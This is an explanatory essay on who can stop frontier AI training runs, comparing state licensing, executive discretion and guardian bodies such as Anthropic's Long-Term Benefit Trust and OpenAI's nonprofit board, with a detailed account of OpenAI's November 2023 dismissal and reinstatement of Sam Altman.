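# Corporate boards and benefit trusts as authorities over building frontier AI models

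## The third candidate: a body that is neither the state nor management

Some artificial intelligence (AI) companies have given a say over their conduct to people who neither manage the company nor work for a government. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a nonprofit above its business. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a trust whose trustees elect most of the company's directors. Both companies build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. According to the law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, the founders departed from the usual form of an American startup because they expected the technology to bring great benefits but feared that it might also do great damage.

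A training run is the computation that produces a model, along with any later computation that makes it more capable, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. When a company plans a run that is expected to produce a more capable model than any it has built, there are three candidates for the power to refuse: a public authority that issues licences, the company's own executives, and a guardian body. A guardian body is a board, committee or trust, outside management and the state, whose job is to hold the company to a public purpose.

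### A licence from the state

Under state licensing, a company needs a public authority's permission to build or release a model. US Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, has proposed a similar system of charters for AI companies, modelled on the oversight of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its right to operate, a smaller one would apply to a new federal authority, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Jayapal has published a framework but has not yet introduced a bill.

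On 10 November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would make developers give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release, for a 30-day review that officials could extend by another 30 days. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that release would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations, but a developer could go ahead if the government missed its own deadline. The review would take place after the model was trained. A third plan, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only systems that a company already offers to others, which excludes models still in training.

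None of these proposals is law, and no federal statute in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, requires a developer to get permission before training a frontier model. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for showing models to the government before release. Section 3(c) of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says the framework does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. According to the lawyer Tam's summary in *United States*, state laws such as California's require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The nearest thing to a training licence is an export rule of November 2026. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing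 Power* (2026) says suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will provide large-scale remote computing to entities tied to China and certain other countries. The rule governs who gets the computing and applies to foreign customers.

In June 2026, the US government nonetheless directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, after concerns that users could get round their safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so on 12 June it suspended both models for everyone, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) recounts. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, except for some on Mythos 5 outside the United States.

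Critics see a licensing system developing without a statute. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, applies the phrase "de facto" licensing to the administration's framework, which the White House had not published by mid-October. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues that the executive branch disclaims vetting before release while keeping ways to hold a model back or pull it from the market. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to the opposite weakness, that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to join. These criticisms can both be right, because the government may have strong informal leverage over companies it has noticed and no routine check on the rest. The June directive concerned access to finished models, not the training of new ones.

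### The executives' own judgement

Management discretion means that a company's executives alone decide whether to build or release a model. This is the default when the law requires no permission and the company has given nobody else authority over the decision.

When Anthropic announced its trust, it argued that the default rules of company law serve the public worse as a company's externalities grow. An externality is a cost or benefit that a deal imposes on someone outside it, such as pollution from a factory. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over prices and terms, but the general public has no contract through which to charge for the risks it bears. Anthropic thinks the externalities of AI may be larger than any before, from threats to national security to economic disruption. It saw no conflict between public benefit and commercial success in most daily decisions,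 but it wanted an additional body for extreme events.

Anthropic was explaining its own design here. Large externalities are a reason to doubt that executives should decide alone, but they are also the standard reason for public regulation, so they don't by themselves justify a private trust. Anthropic answered that the technology was moving so fast that the laws and social norms that restrain other hazardous industries had not caught up. On that reasoning, a guardian body fills a gap that a legislature might later close. The company also called its trust an experiment and said it was not ready to offer it as an example for others.

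### How a Delaware company works

A guardian body can act only through company law, which for the American developers mostly means Delaware law. A company can incorporate in Delaware without having offices there. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public, lists Delaware as the state of incorporation and San Francisco as the address.

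The shareholders of such a company, whom Delaware law calls stockholders, elect the directors and may remove them. The directors, acting together as the board, choose and oversee the chief executive, and may dismiss him or her. The chief executive and the other officers hire the staff and run the company. The board can also delegate part of its work, such as examining the accounts, to a committee of its own members, which acts for the board within the limits the board has set.

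Officers plan and start a training run. A board may see the computing budget, but it decides whether to go ahead with the run only if the officers bring it the decision or the board has reserved such decisions for itself.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which means they must act with care and put the interests of those they serve before their own. In an ordinary company, they owe this duty to the corporation and its shareholders. Lawyers have long argued over how far directors may favour anyone else, such as customers or the general public. In its announcement, Anthropic set that debate aside and pointed out that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in shares. Even a director who may lawfully weigh the public interest therefore has little reason to put it first.

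The most important shareholders in a young technology company are usually venture capital firms. Fan and Nguyen write that these investors ask for board seats and preferred stock, which carries extra privileges, and often end up with most of the votes. They cite a court case about the startup NetScaler, in which the venture firm Sequoia came to own 60% of the company while the founder kept 3%. A board that answers to such investors can check the chief executive on behalf of people who want a return, because it can hire and fire senior managers and approve budgets or a sale of the company.

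An ordinary board can also back down under pressure. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned amid a scandal on 12 November 2026, while the board was reportedly preparing to remove him. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value over the following days. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. The board had the power to choose the chief executive throughout, but by 23 November it had reinstated him after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors to do so.

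### Changing who votes and what directors owe

Founders who dislike this default can change it in several ways, and the AI companies have combined them.

One way is to issue classes of shares with different voting rights. Anthropic's plan for its public offering has five classes. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, public investors buy Class A shares with one vote each, and all the Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1%. It belongs to Founder LLC, a company through which Anthropic's seven co-founders vote. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that the Class F share has no economic rights, while Class N, meant mainly for business partners, has no general vote. An investor can therefore own a large part of the company without controlling it. The trustees hold a further share,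 Class T, which lets them elect a majority of the directors.

A company can also have a nonprofit parent. A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not distribute profits to owners, so its board must serve the purpose in its charter. A nonprofit that controls a business chooses the business's directors, as shareholders otherwise would. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no for-profit arm. Sam Altman, one of its founders and later its chief executive, described the lack of owners as an advantage: "It's not like we have a duty to shareholders." Training advanced models turned out to require more money than donors gave, so OpenAI took outside investment. Fan and Nguyen put Microsoft's commitment at $1 billion in 2019 and $13.75 billion in all. They find it notable that Microsoft, the largest investor, got no board seat, since a lead investor normally would.

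The public benefit corporation (PBC) changes directors' duties but not who votes. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its founding document. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Very large companies can also take this form. With an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would be the most valuable PBC in the world, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The directors themselves decide how to balance these interests. Anthropic says the form legally allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public, which is why the company added a trust.

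That trust is a purpose trust, which serves a purpose and has no named beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, the beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. Delaware permits purpose trusts by statute. Morley, Berger and Simmerman designed this one as Anthropic's outside lawyers and gave it the same purpose as the company (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). After consulting the company's directors and chief executive, the sitting trustees choose new ones, much as the directors of a nonprofit hospital choose new directors. Because there is no beneficiary to enforce the trust, the agreement gives that right to the company and certain long-standing shareholders.

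### Guardian bodies, ordinary boards and safety teams

OpenAI's nonprofit board governs the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company. In November 2023 the nonprofit's earlier board dismissed Altman, who returned five days later.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), part of the Foundation's board, oversees safety at OpenAI and can veto the release of a model.

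The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors through the Class T share. They have a power of appointment, which lets them choose and remove directors but not make the company's decisions themselves.

Outside directors on an ordinary board do not work for the chief executive either, but shareholders elect them and can replace them, and the directors owe their duty to the shareholders. They may well stop a dangerous project because it could ruin the company. If the project endangers only outsiders and promises a large profit, no one holds them to account for approving it. The members of a guardian body are there to serve a public purpose and, at least on paper, do not owe their seats to investors.

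The staff of internal safety groups may care about the public as much as any trustee does, and they usually know far more about the model because they test it. But a group that reports to the chief executive can only advise the person whose plans it criticises, and that person sets its budget and can overrule it, dismiss its members or dissolve it. Recent proposals try to change that reporting line. Jayapal's framework would have an independent chief safety officer report to the board. In a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September 2026, leading AI companies promised internal teams to monitor their models' capabilities, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. The committee is to meet by 31 January 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report from iDNES.cz. Whether it will amount to a guardian body depends on who appoints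 its members and whether it can do more than report.

Some existing bodies come close to fitting this description. Founder LLC has a stated public role, since Anthropic's filing describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". But its members include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, so it is a management body with votes rather than a guardian body. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members, according to The Standard, are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither manages Anthropic, but the committee has only the authority the full board chooses to give it.

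Fan and Nguyen regard the special structures at the AI companies as full of conflicts of interest. They propose that corporate law instead require every AI startup to have a safety committee of that sort on its board. The state would require the committee, but its members would be the company's own directors, who would still owe their places to whoever elects the board.

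## What it takes to block a training run

A guardian body has a credible block over a training run when management wants to go ahead but expects that the body would refuse, that staff would obey, and that the refusal would stand until the body itself lifted it. The definition depends on management's expectations because they shape its plans. Executives who expect a lasting refusal will redesign the run or drop it, perhaps without ever asking, but they have little reason to wait if they think the refusal would collapse within a week.

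Their forecast may be wrong in either direction. If they overestimate the body's power to stop a run, they hold back even though it could not have stopped them, and the block is still credible. If they underestimate that power, they start the run and the body stops it, causing an open conflict in the company that a credible block would have prevented.

### Five powers and one planned run

Company documents can give a guardian body several kinds of power over a run. To compare them, imagine a company that wants to start a three-month run on 1 March. Its safety staff suspect that the finished model could carry out cyberattacks by itself, and the guardian body's members would oppose the run if they knew what the staff know.

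If the members have a veto over training and vote no in February, the officers are not allowed to start the run. But a veto covers only specified acts, and the one held by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee covers releases. If the body in the example had only a veto over releases, the run would finish at the end of May, and the members could then keep the model from customers.

The power to appoint directors, which Anthropic's trust holds, can block a run only indirectly. A body with this power replaces some of the directors, and the new board orders the chief executive to cancel the run. This can work if the body learns of the plan early and has candidates ready. If it learns late, most of the training may be over before the new directors take their seats. The new directors also decide for themselves, so one chosen for her caution may still approve the run after hearing from the executives.

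Dismissing the chief executive stops a training run if the successor cancels it, but the successor may want the run just as much because the company still has the same competitors and investors. Dismissal is also a drastic response to a dispute over one run, so a chief executive may doubt that the body with this power would use it. Anthropic's trustees cannot directly dismiss its chief executive, Dario Amodei. As NDTV Profit points out, the prospectus (the part of the registration statement written for investors) lets them change the board, which would then have to dismiss him.

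A right to be notified obliges the company to tell the body about the run, but does not by itself let the body stop it. If notice arrives on 20 February and training starts on 1 March, a body that also has an appointment power has nine days to use it.

If the members have only a right to advise, they can write to the chief executive that the run should wait, but he can go ahead anyway. If he finds the letter convincing and postpones the run, the decision is still his, and he could reverse it the following week.

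### Five conditions for a block

Whichever power a body holds, its refusal stops a run only if five conditions hold:

1. The decision comes before the body.
2. The body learns enough, early enough.
3. Its members are willing to refuse.
4. Staff and suppliers carry out the refusal.
5. Nobody overrules or replaces the body afterwards.

Each is necessary, because in the example the run goes ahead if any one of them fails while the other four hold.

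Suppose the company's rules send every "major new model" to the body for approval, and the officers class the March run as an update to an existing model. The members would have refused, but nobody asks them. The body can therefore block a run only if a rule sends it the decision or it has the power to take up the decision itself. If the body can only appoint directors, the decision must reach the directors it chose. Otherwise, trustees could fill every board seat and still have no say over training.

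Suppose the officers do ask for approval, on 25 February, and submit a ten-page summary written by the team that wants the run. The summary leaves out the suspicion about cyberattacks, and the members approve. If the safety staff reach them in May, the members learn of the suspicion when the run is nearly over. The members need access to the people who tested the earlier models, and enough technical knowledge to understand them.

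A member needs both independence and a duty to the public to be willing to refuse a training run. She is independent if she would not lose her seat, her salary or the value of her shares by refusing. Independence is not enough without a duty to the public, which the outside directors of an ordinary company lack. A member who has that duty but also holds a fortune in company stock has a strong motive to judge the danger acceptable. Even someone with no money at stake may hesitate if she believes that the company does more good than its rivals and that a refusal would ruin it. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur, raises a commercial form of this concern in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), arguing that Anthropic cannot let itself fall too far behind while it takes a more cautious approach.

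A vote to block a training run does not stop it by itself. If the engineers side with the chief executive, they can continue the run under another project name or threaten to resign together. Suppliers normally take instructions from the customer's officers and have no particular reason to check whether a board or trust has objected. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic manages its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". A cloud company that sees busy chips therefore probably cannot tell a forbidden run from ordinary work for customers, so enforcing the vote depends mostly on the staff who assign the machines.

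The fifth condition fails when someone with authority over the body, or leverage over its members, undoes the refusal. Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 undid his dismissal in this way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's co-founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Such a provision can weaken a refusal even if no one uses it, because executives who expect to win a vote to overrule the body have less reason to comply.

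If all five conditions hold, the run does not take place at that company. A rival may still train a similar model.

### How the odds multiply

Some invented numbers show why a body that looks strong on every count can still be a weak check. Suppose each condition holds with probability 0.8 and the five are independent, meaning that whether one holds tells us nothing about the others. The chance that all of them hold is

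0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

If each of the five conditions has an independent 0.8 chance of holding, the block succeeds about a third of the time. If one condition falls to 0.3, perhaps because the officers rarely bring training decisions to the board or trust, the chance drops to 0.8⁴ × 0.3, or about 12%. Making the other four certain would raise it only to 30%, while restoring the weak one to 0.8 would raise it to 33%. A company that wants a stronger check should therefore start with the weakest condition.

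Real conditions are unlikely to be independent. If each still holds 80% of the time, but they always hold or fail together, the block succeeds 80% of the time. If no two conditions ever fail in the same case, the five separate 20% shares of failures cover every case, and the block never succeeds. Something like the second pattern could happen if executives stopped bringing decisions to a body because it had shown it was willing to refuse.

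The executives' attitude is a more plausible link between the conditions. Suppose that in 60% of cases they cooperate with the body and all five conditions are certain to hold. In the other 40% they resist, and each condition independently has a 50% chance of holding. Each condition still holds 80% of the time overall, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The block succeeds in about 61% of all cases, compared with 33% if the conditions were fully independent. But when the executives resist, which is the situation the company created the body for, the block succeeds only 0.5⁵ of the time, or about 3%.

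The numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. A block's credibility depends on its chance of success when management wants the run, and a good record with cooperative executives may be very little evidence of that.

### Why a release is easier to stop than a training run

A release has a clear date, when the company announces the model and customers start to use it, so outsiders can see whether the company has gone ahead after being refused permission. A training run has no public launch and many possible starting points. Engineers try a method on small models, scale it up, stop when something breaks, and resume from a saved copy. After the main run, they continue with reinforcement learning, which also counts as training.

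A body that forbids a training run has to specify which steps it forbids. If it requires its approval for runs above a certain amount of computing, the officers can split the work into smaller runs. If it forbids only pretraining, later reinforcement learning on an older model may still produce the ability its members feared. If it halts a run partway, the saved copy of the model remains, and a small team can resume training without telling anyone outside the company.

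Board or trust members also have less evidence when deciding whether to block a training run than when deciding whether to block a release, because staff can't yet test the finished model and have only forecasts based on earlier or smaller ones. The members must refuse on a suspicion, against executives who can point to the expected revenue. They could wait for tests during the run, but by then the model may already have much of the ability that worries them.

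A company can use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Tom's Hardware estimates that of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% of the total went to serving customers. Anthropic does not disclose this breakdown. Mowshowitz thinks the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. A model can write code and run experiments for its successor without having any outside customers. A veto over release would not stop that work, and someone could still steal the model from the servers that store it.

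A release also leaves more room for compromise than a training run does. Observer reports that on 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and offered Mythos only to vetted organisations. Members who worry about cyberattacks might accept this arrangement. Before training, they can ask for a smaller run or different training data, but they cannot restrict access to abilities that nobody has yet observed.

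### Computing power paid for in advance

Developers reserve computing power years before they use it. In its amended filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer. It owes $70.7 billion of this in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest runs to 2045. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion.

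Press and commentary also give lower figures, which count less or mix different things. The smallest is $417 billion, which Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, describe as future leases of computing and infrastructure. The German article *Anthropic-Aktie kommt* describes it as minimum payments under contracts that Anthropic signed or extended during 2026. *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, a UA.News article relaying a Fortune report, instead dates the agreements to the end of 2025. It adds $125–150 billion of reserved capacity, for a total of $542–567 billion.

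The figure of about $800 billion was calculated by journalists and commentators because Anthropic left the total blank in its October filing. Tom's Hardware counted contracts for AI chips, while Mowshowitz gives the same round number for all computing commitments. MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion, but International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions that this combines firm commitments with possible spending. On 2 November, Anthropic filled in the blank with $895.4 billion. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that this excludes another $150–175 billion of potential payments under arrangements without a fixed dollar amount.

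How much of this spending Anthropic could avoid matters as much as the total. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, based on an earlier confidential prospectus, put planned spending with six partners at $518 billion or more over a decade. Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of that or would have to pay it even if it did not use the computers. According to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion under its Amazon contract by April 2036 and pay any shortfall. It can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. By contrast, Anthropic could cancel most of its agreements with Elon Musk's company xAI, which Reuters put at up to $84.5 billion, with 90 days' notice.

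Stopping one run would cost less than these totals. Suppose the March run needed, for three months, a tenth of the capacity behind the $70.7 billion bill. Its share would be about $1.8 billion, which Anthropic would owe even if it cancelled the run, and this gives executives a reason to use the machines. But Anthropic has said that customers want more computing than it can supply, so it could probably sell at least part of the freed capacity. Refusing a single run in advance may therefore cost less than refusing a release, when the company has already used the computing and would have nothing to sell in return.

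A long halt to all training could make it hard for Anthropic to pay for its computing deals. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered, more than twice the company's annual revenue at the pace of the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic must keep growing to pay for them, and it may struggle to grow with ageing models while its rivals improve theirs.

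Other companies would share the losses from a blocked training run. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, identifies roughly $35 billion of debt raised to buy the Google-designed chips that Anthropic leases. The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed, under certain conditions, to support much of that financing if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders and suppliers would therefore have their own reasons to press a guardian body to relent. Amazon has no vote at Anthropic and no seat on its board, according to Mint, but it has agreed to lend up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity. If a guardian body slowed the growth of that capacity, Anthropic could lose part of the loan.

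Advance commitments thus make members less willing to refuse a training run and give more people a motive to reverse a refusal. A board or trust that objects before management signs the contracts avoids much of this pressure, but nobody has designed the run by then, and members have even less evidence of danger.

### Hard cases for the definition

A body that can delay a training run only for a fixed time does not have a credible block. If its members can hold up a run for 60 days, executives can ask 60 days earlier and then proceed without the body's consent. The delay may still give safety staff time for tests and the members time to use any other power they have. It may even end a run, for example if a rival releases a better model in the meantime. But if the run must wait until the members are satisfied with the safety tests, they can withhold approval indefinitely, and management has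 to treat the delay as a refusal.

A body that nobody has ever asked to approve a training run is harder to judge, because two opposite situations leave the same record. Executives may be bypassing the body, in which case the first condition fails and there is no block. Or they may drop plans they know it would refuse before anyone writes a proposal, in which case the block works without any recorded refusal. To tell which is happening, an investigator would have to look at the plans that never reached the body and find out whether officers shrank or abandoned runs because they expected a refusal, or approved such runs themselves. If the company's rules require officers to submit every large run, and the body has seen none while new models keep appearing, bypassing is the better explanation.

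In the remaining case, the body refuses a run that management had already decided against. For example, the chief executive has doubts about the March run and wants to postpone it, and the body votes to forbid it. The run stops because of management's decision, not the body's vote. The test is whether the run would have gone ahead if the members had kept silent, and it also applies to the pauses in training that AI companies announced in 2026.

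Anthropic's position makes the test difficult to apply. In September 2026, Amodei publicly called for companies to slow the improvement of AI models. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down. If the other companies agreed and Anthropic's board then voted to postpone a run, the board would be doing what the chief executive had already asked for, so the vote would not be evidence that the directors could have stopped him.

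Even so, such a vote can have an effect later. If the chief executive changes his mind in April and wants the run because a competitor has moved ahead, he faces a refusal that is already in force. The body then has a credible block if he expects that refusal to stand.

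## Formal and real authority: OpenAI's board in November 2023

Company documents specify who has the right to refuse a training run, but not what would happen after a refusal, which is what executives who want the run care about. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their directors, that top executives may dominate those directors, and that the executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

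### Who decides when the board knows less

Their model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who works for her. One of their examples is a board and its management. The two can carry out one of several projects or none, and the projects look identical until somebody studies them. The board has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and management has probability e. An informed board picks the project it likes best, which is worth B to it. An uninformed board relies on management, which recommends its own favourite if it is informed. The board accepts, because choosing blindly could be much worse.

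On average, management's favourite is worth αB to the board, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the two sides' interests agree. Before subtracting the cost of its own enquiries, the board can therefore expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB.

Suppose a board understands one proposal in ten well enough to judge it (E = 0.1), while management understands nine in ten (e = 0.9). The board decides for itself in 10% of cases. In another 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, it follows management's recommendation, and in the remaining 9% neither side knows enough and nothing happens. The board has formal authority in all cases, but management has real authority in about eight out of ten.

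This result depends on Aghion and Tirole's assumption that α is above zero, meaning that the board gains on average from the project management prefers, so accepting it beats doing nothing. A guardian body exists for cases where this assumption may be false. If management's preferred project could do the public great harm, its expected value to the body may be negative, and an uninformed body should refuse. But the body must first suspect the harm, and most of its information comes from management.

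Aghion and Tirole write that control also moves to subordinates when a superior has too much to supervise, when a decision is too urgent to investigate, or when several superiors must all agree before intervening. They note that directors who first see an annual report when it is finished usually have to approve it.

In the paper's main model, the agent cannot quit. The paper mentions that a right to quit would matter if the board's choice could seriously harm the agent, but it does not develop the point. In 2023, OpenAI's directors knew less than the executives and also faced staff who could leave.

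### A board that owed investors nothing

In 2023 the board of a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., still governed all of OpenAI, including the company the nonprofit had set up in 2019 to take outside investment, with a cap on what investors could earn. When it announced Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said that most directors were independent, that the independent directors held no equity, and that the board's fundamental responsibility was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is better than people at most work, benefits all of humanity.

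Few guardian bodies have had more formal authority than OpenAI's board had in November 2023. Its directors had no duty to maximise investors' returns, and no investor could vote them out. The board governed all of OpenAI's activities, so it could presumably have forbidden a training run as well as dismissed a chief executive.

The money came largely from Microsoft. An investor without a vote can influence what a laboratory trains, as Microsoft's first negotiations with OpenAI illustrate. The journalist Karen Hao describes them in her book on OpenAI, which draws on more than 300 interviews, and 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) retells the episode. Several Microsoft executives had agreed to a first investment, but Bill Gates objected. OpenAI's game-playing systems and cube-solving robot hand did not impress him. He wanted a research assistant that could read books, grasp scientific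 ideas and answer questions about them. The language model GPT-2 came closest, so the researchers decided to train a larger one on more data, hoping to win his approval.

By 2023, OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft had grown. Altman testified that after ChatGPT came out, it became clear the company would need far more computing power for research and for the public's use of its models (Lopatto, 2026). A board that fell out with Microsoft would therefore have had trouble training any models.

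### How four directors came to agree

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. In sworn testimony from October 2025, posted by a LessWrong user as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said this had not seemed feasible until several directors left for various reasons. He was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". The board could therefore use its power only after changes in its membership that had nothing to do with Altman's conduct.

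Sutskever then took his worries to Toner and the other two independent directors, who asked him for evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever recommended dismissing Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email to the three independent directors only, because he feared that Altman, if he heard of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear".

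The memo named colleagues whom the directors might want to question. Sutskever did not speak to several of the people whose experiences he described, and he recalled no discussion among the directors about speaking to them. He fully believed what Murati told him. Asked about this two years later, he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters.

The independent directors had complaints of their own. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board learned of ChatGPT from Twitter. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she added that this had not surprised her and that she was used to a board that was not very well informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). In the model's terms, the directors knew that E was low.

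### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November, four of the six directors (Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley) signed the document that removed Altman, according to The Verge (2026). Brockman, who chaired the board, did not take part.

Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race on Friday when he joined a video call and Sutskever told him the board was firing him. Altman testified that he called it a terrible way to carry out such a decision, and that the directors told him it was too late to stop. Their public statement cited a "deliberative review process" and concluded that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, but planned to keep him as president. Brockman resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report of three more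 departures, including that of the research director, Jakub Pachocki. According to Brockman, Murati was the only member of management who had known in advance.

By Saturday, according to press reports collected by Fan and Nguyen, pressure from investors and employees had made the board want Altman and Brockman back. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the idea, found the other directors much more supportive, and recalled that the talks ended very quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He also recalled a meeting where the executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in substance, that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent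 with the mission.

Altman and Murati texted each other throughout Sunday. Their messages became evidence at the trial, and Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* reproduces them. In the morning, Altman reported that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree on an arrangement and wanted until the end of the day. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, refused to wait and began preparing a "plan b". In the evening, Murati reported that the directors were convinced of their decision and wanted a new chief executive, other than her, that night. When Altman asked whether the team should send the board its letter, she answered that it would not matter: "They don't care if everyone quits". The directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch.

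The texts also suggest that Murati had rehired Altman while she was interim chief executive, and that D'Angelo knew. Shortly before midnight she accepted Altman's proposal for a petition in which everyone would threaten to quit and join him. If that failed, he wrote, "we have a new thing and the compute and the ip" (intellectual property, the knowledge and software behind OpenAI's models).

On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research laboratory there. The same day nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, about 96%, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, and they rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, gives a later count of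 more than 700 signatures out of about 770 staff, or at least 91%. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had delivered the news of the dismissal, signed too.

Many of these employees had money at stake. The press had reported in October that OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the company could hardly have been worth that much without its chief executive and most of its researchers. Some employees may have signed out of loyalty, or because they believed the mission required it, but one cannot tell from a signature which motive mattered.

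Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board made up of Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and neither Altman nor Brockman got a seat. When Altman formally returned, OpenAI confirmed that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman told the staff that OpenAI had not lost any employees or customers.

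### Was safety the reason?

After Altman's return, the new board asked Taylor and Summers to oversee a review of the events, and they chose the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of their findings but not the report itself (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024).

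According to the summary, the dismissal followed from a loss of trust between the old board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. The reviewers also concluded that the board's public statement accurately described its decision and reasons.

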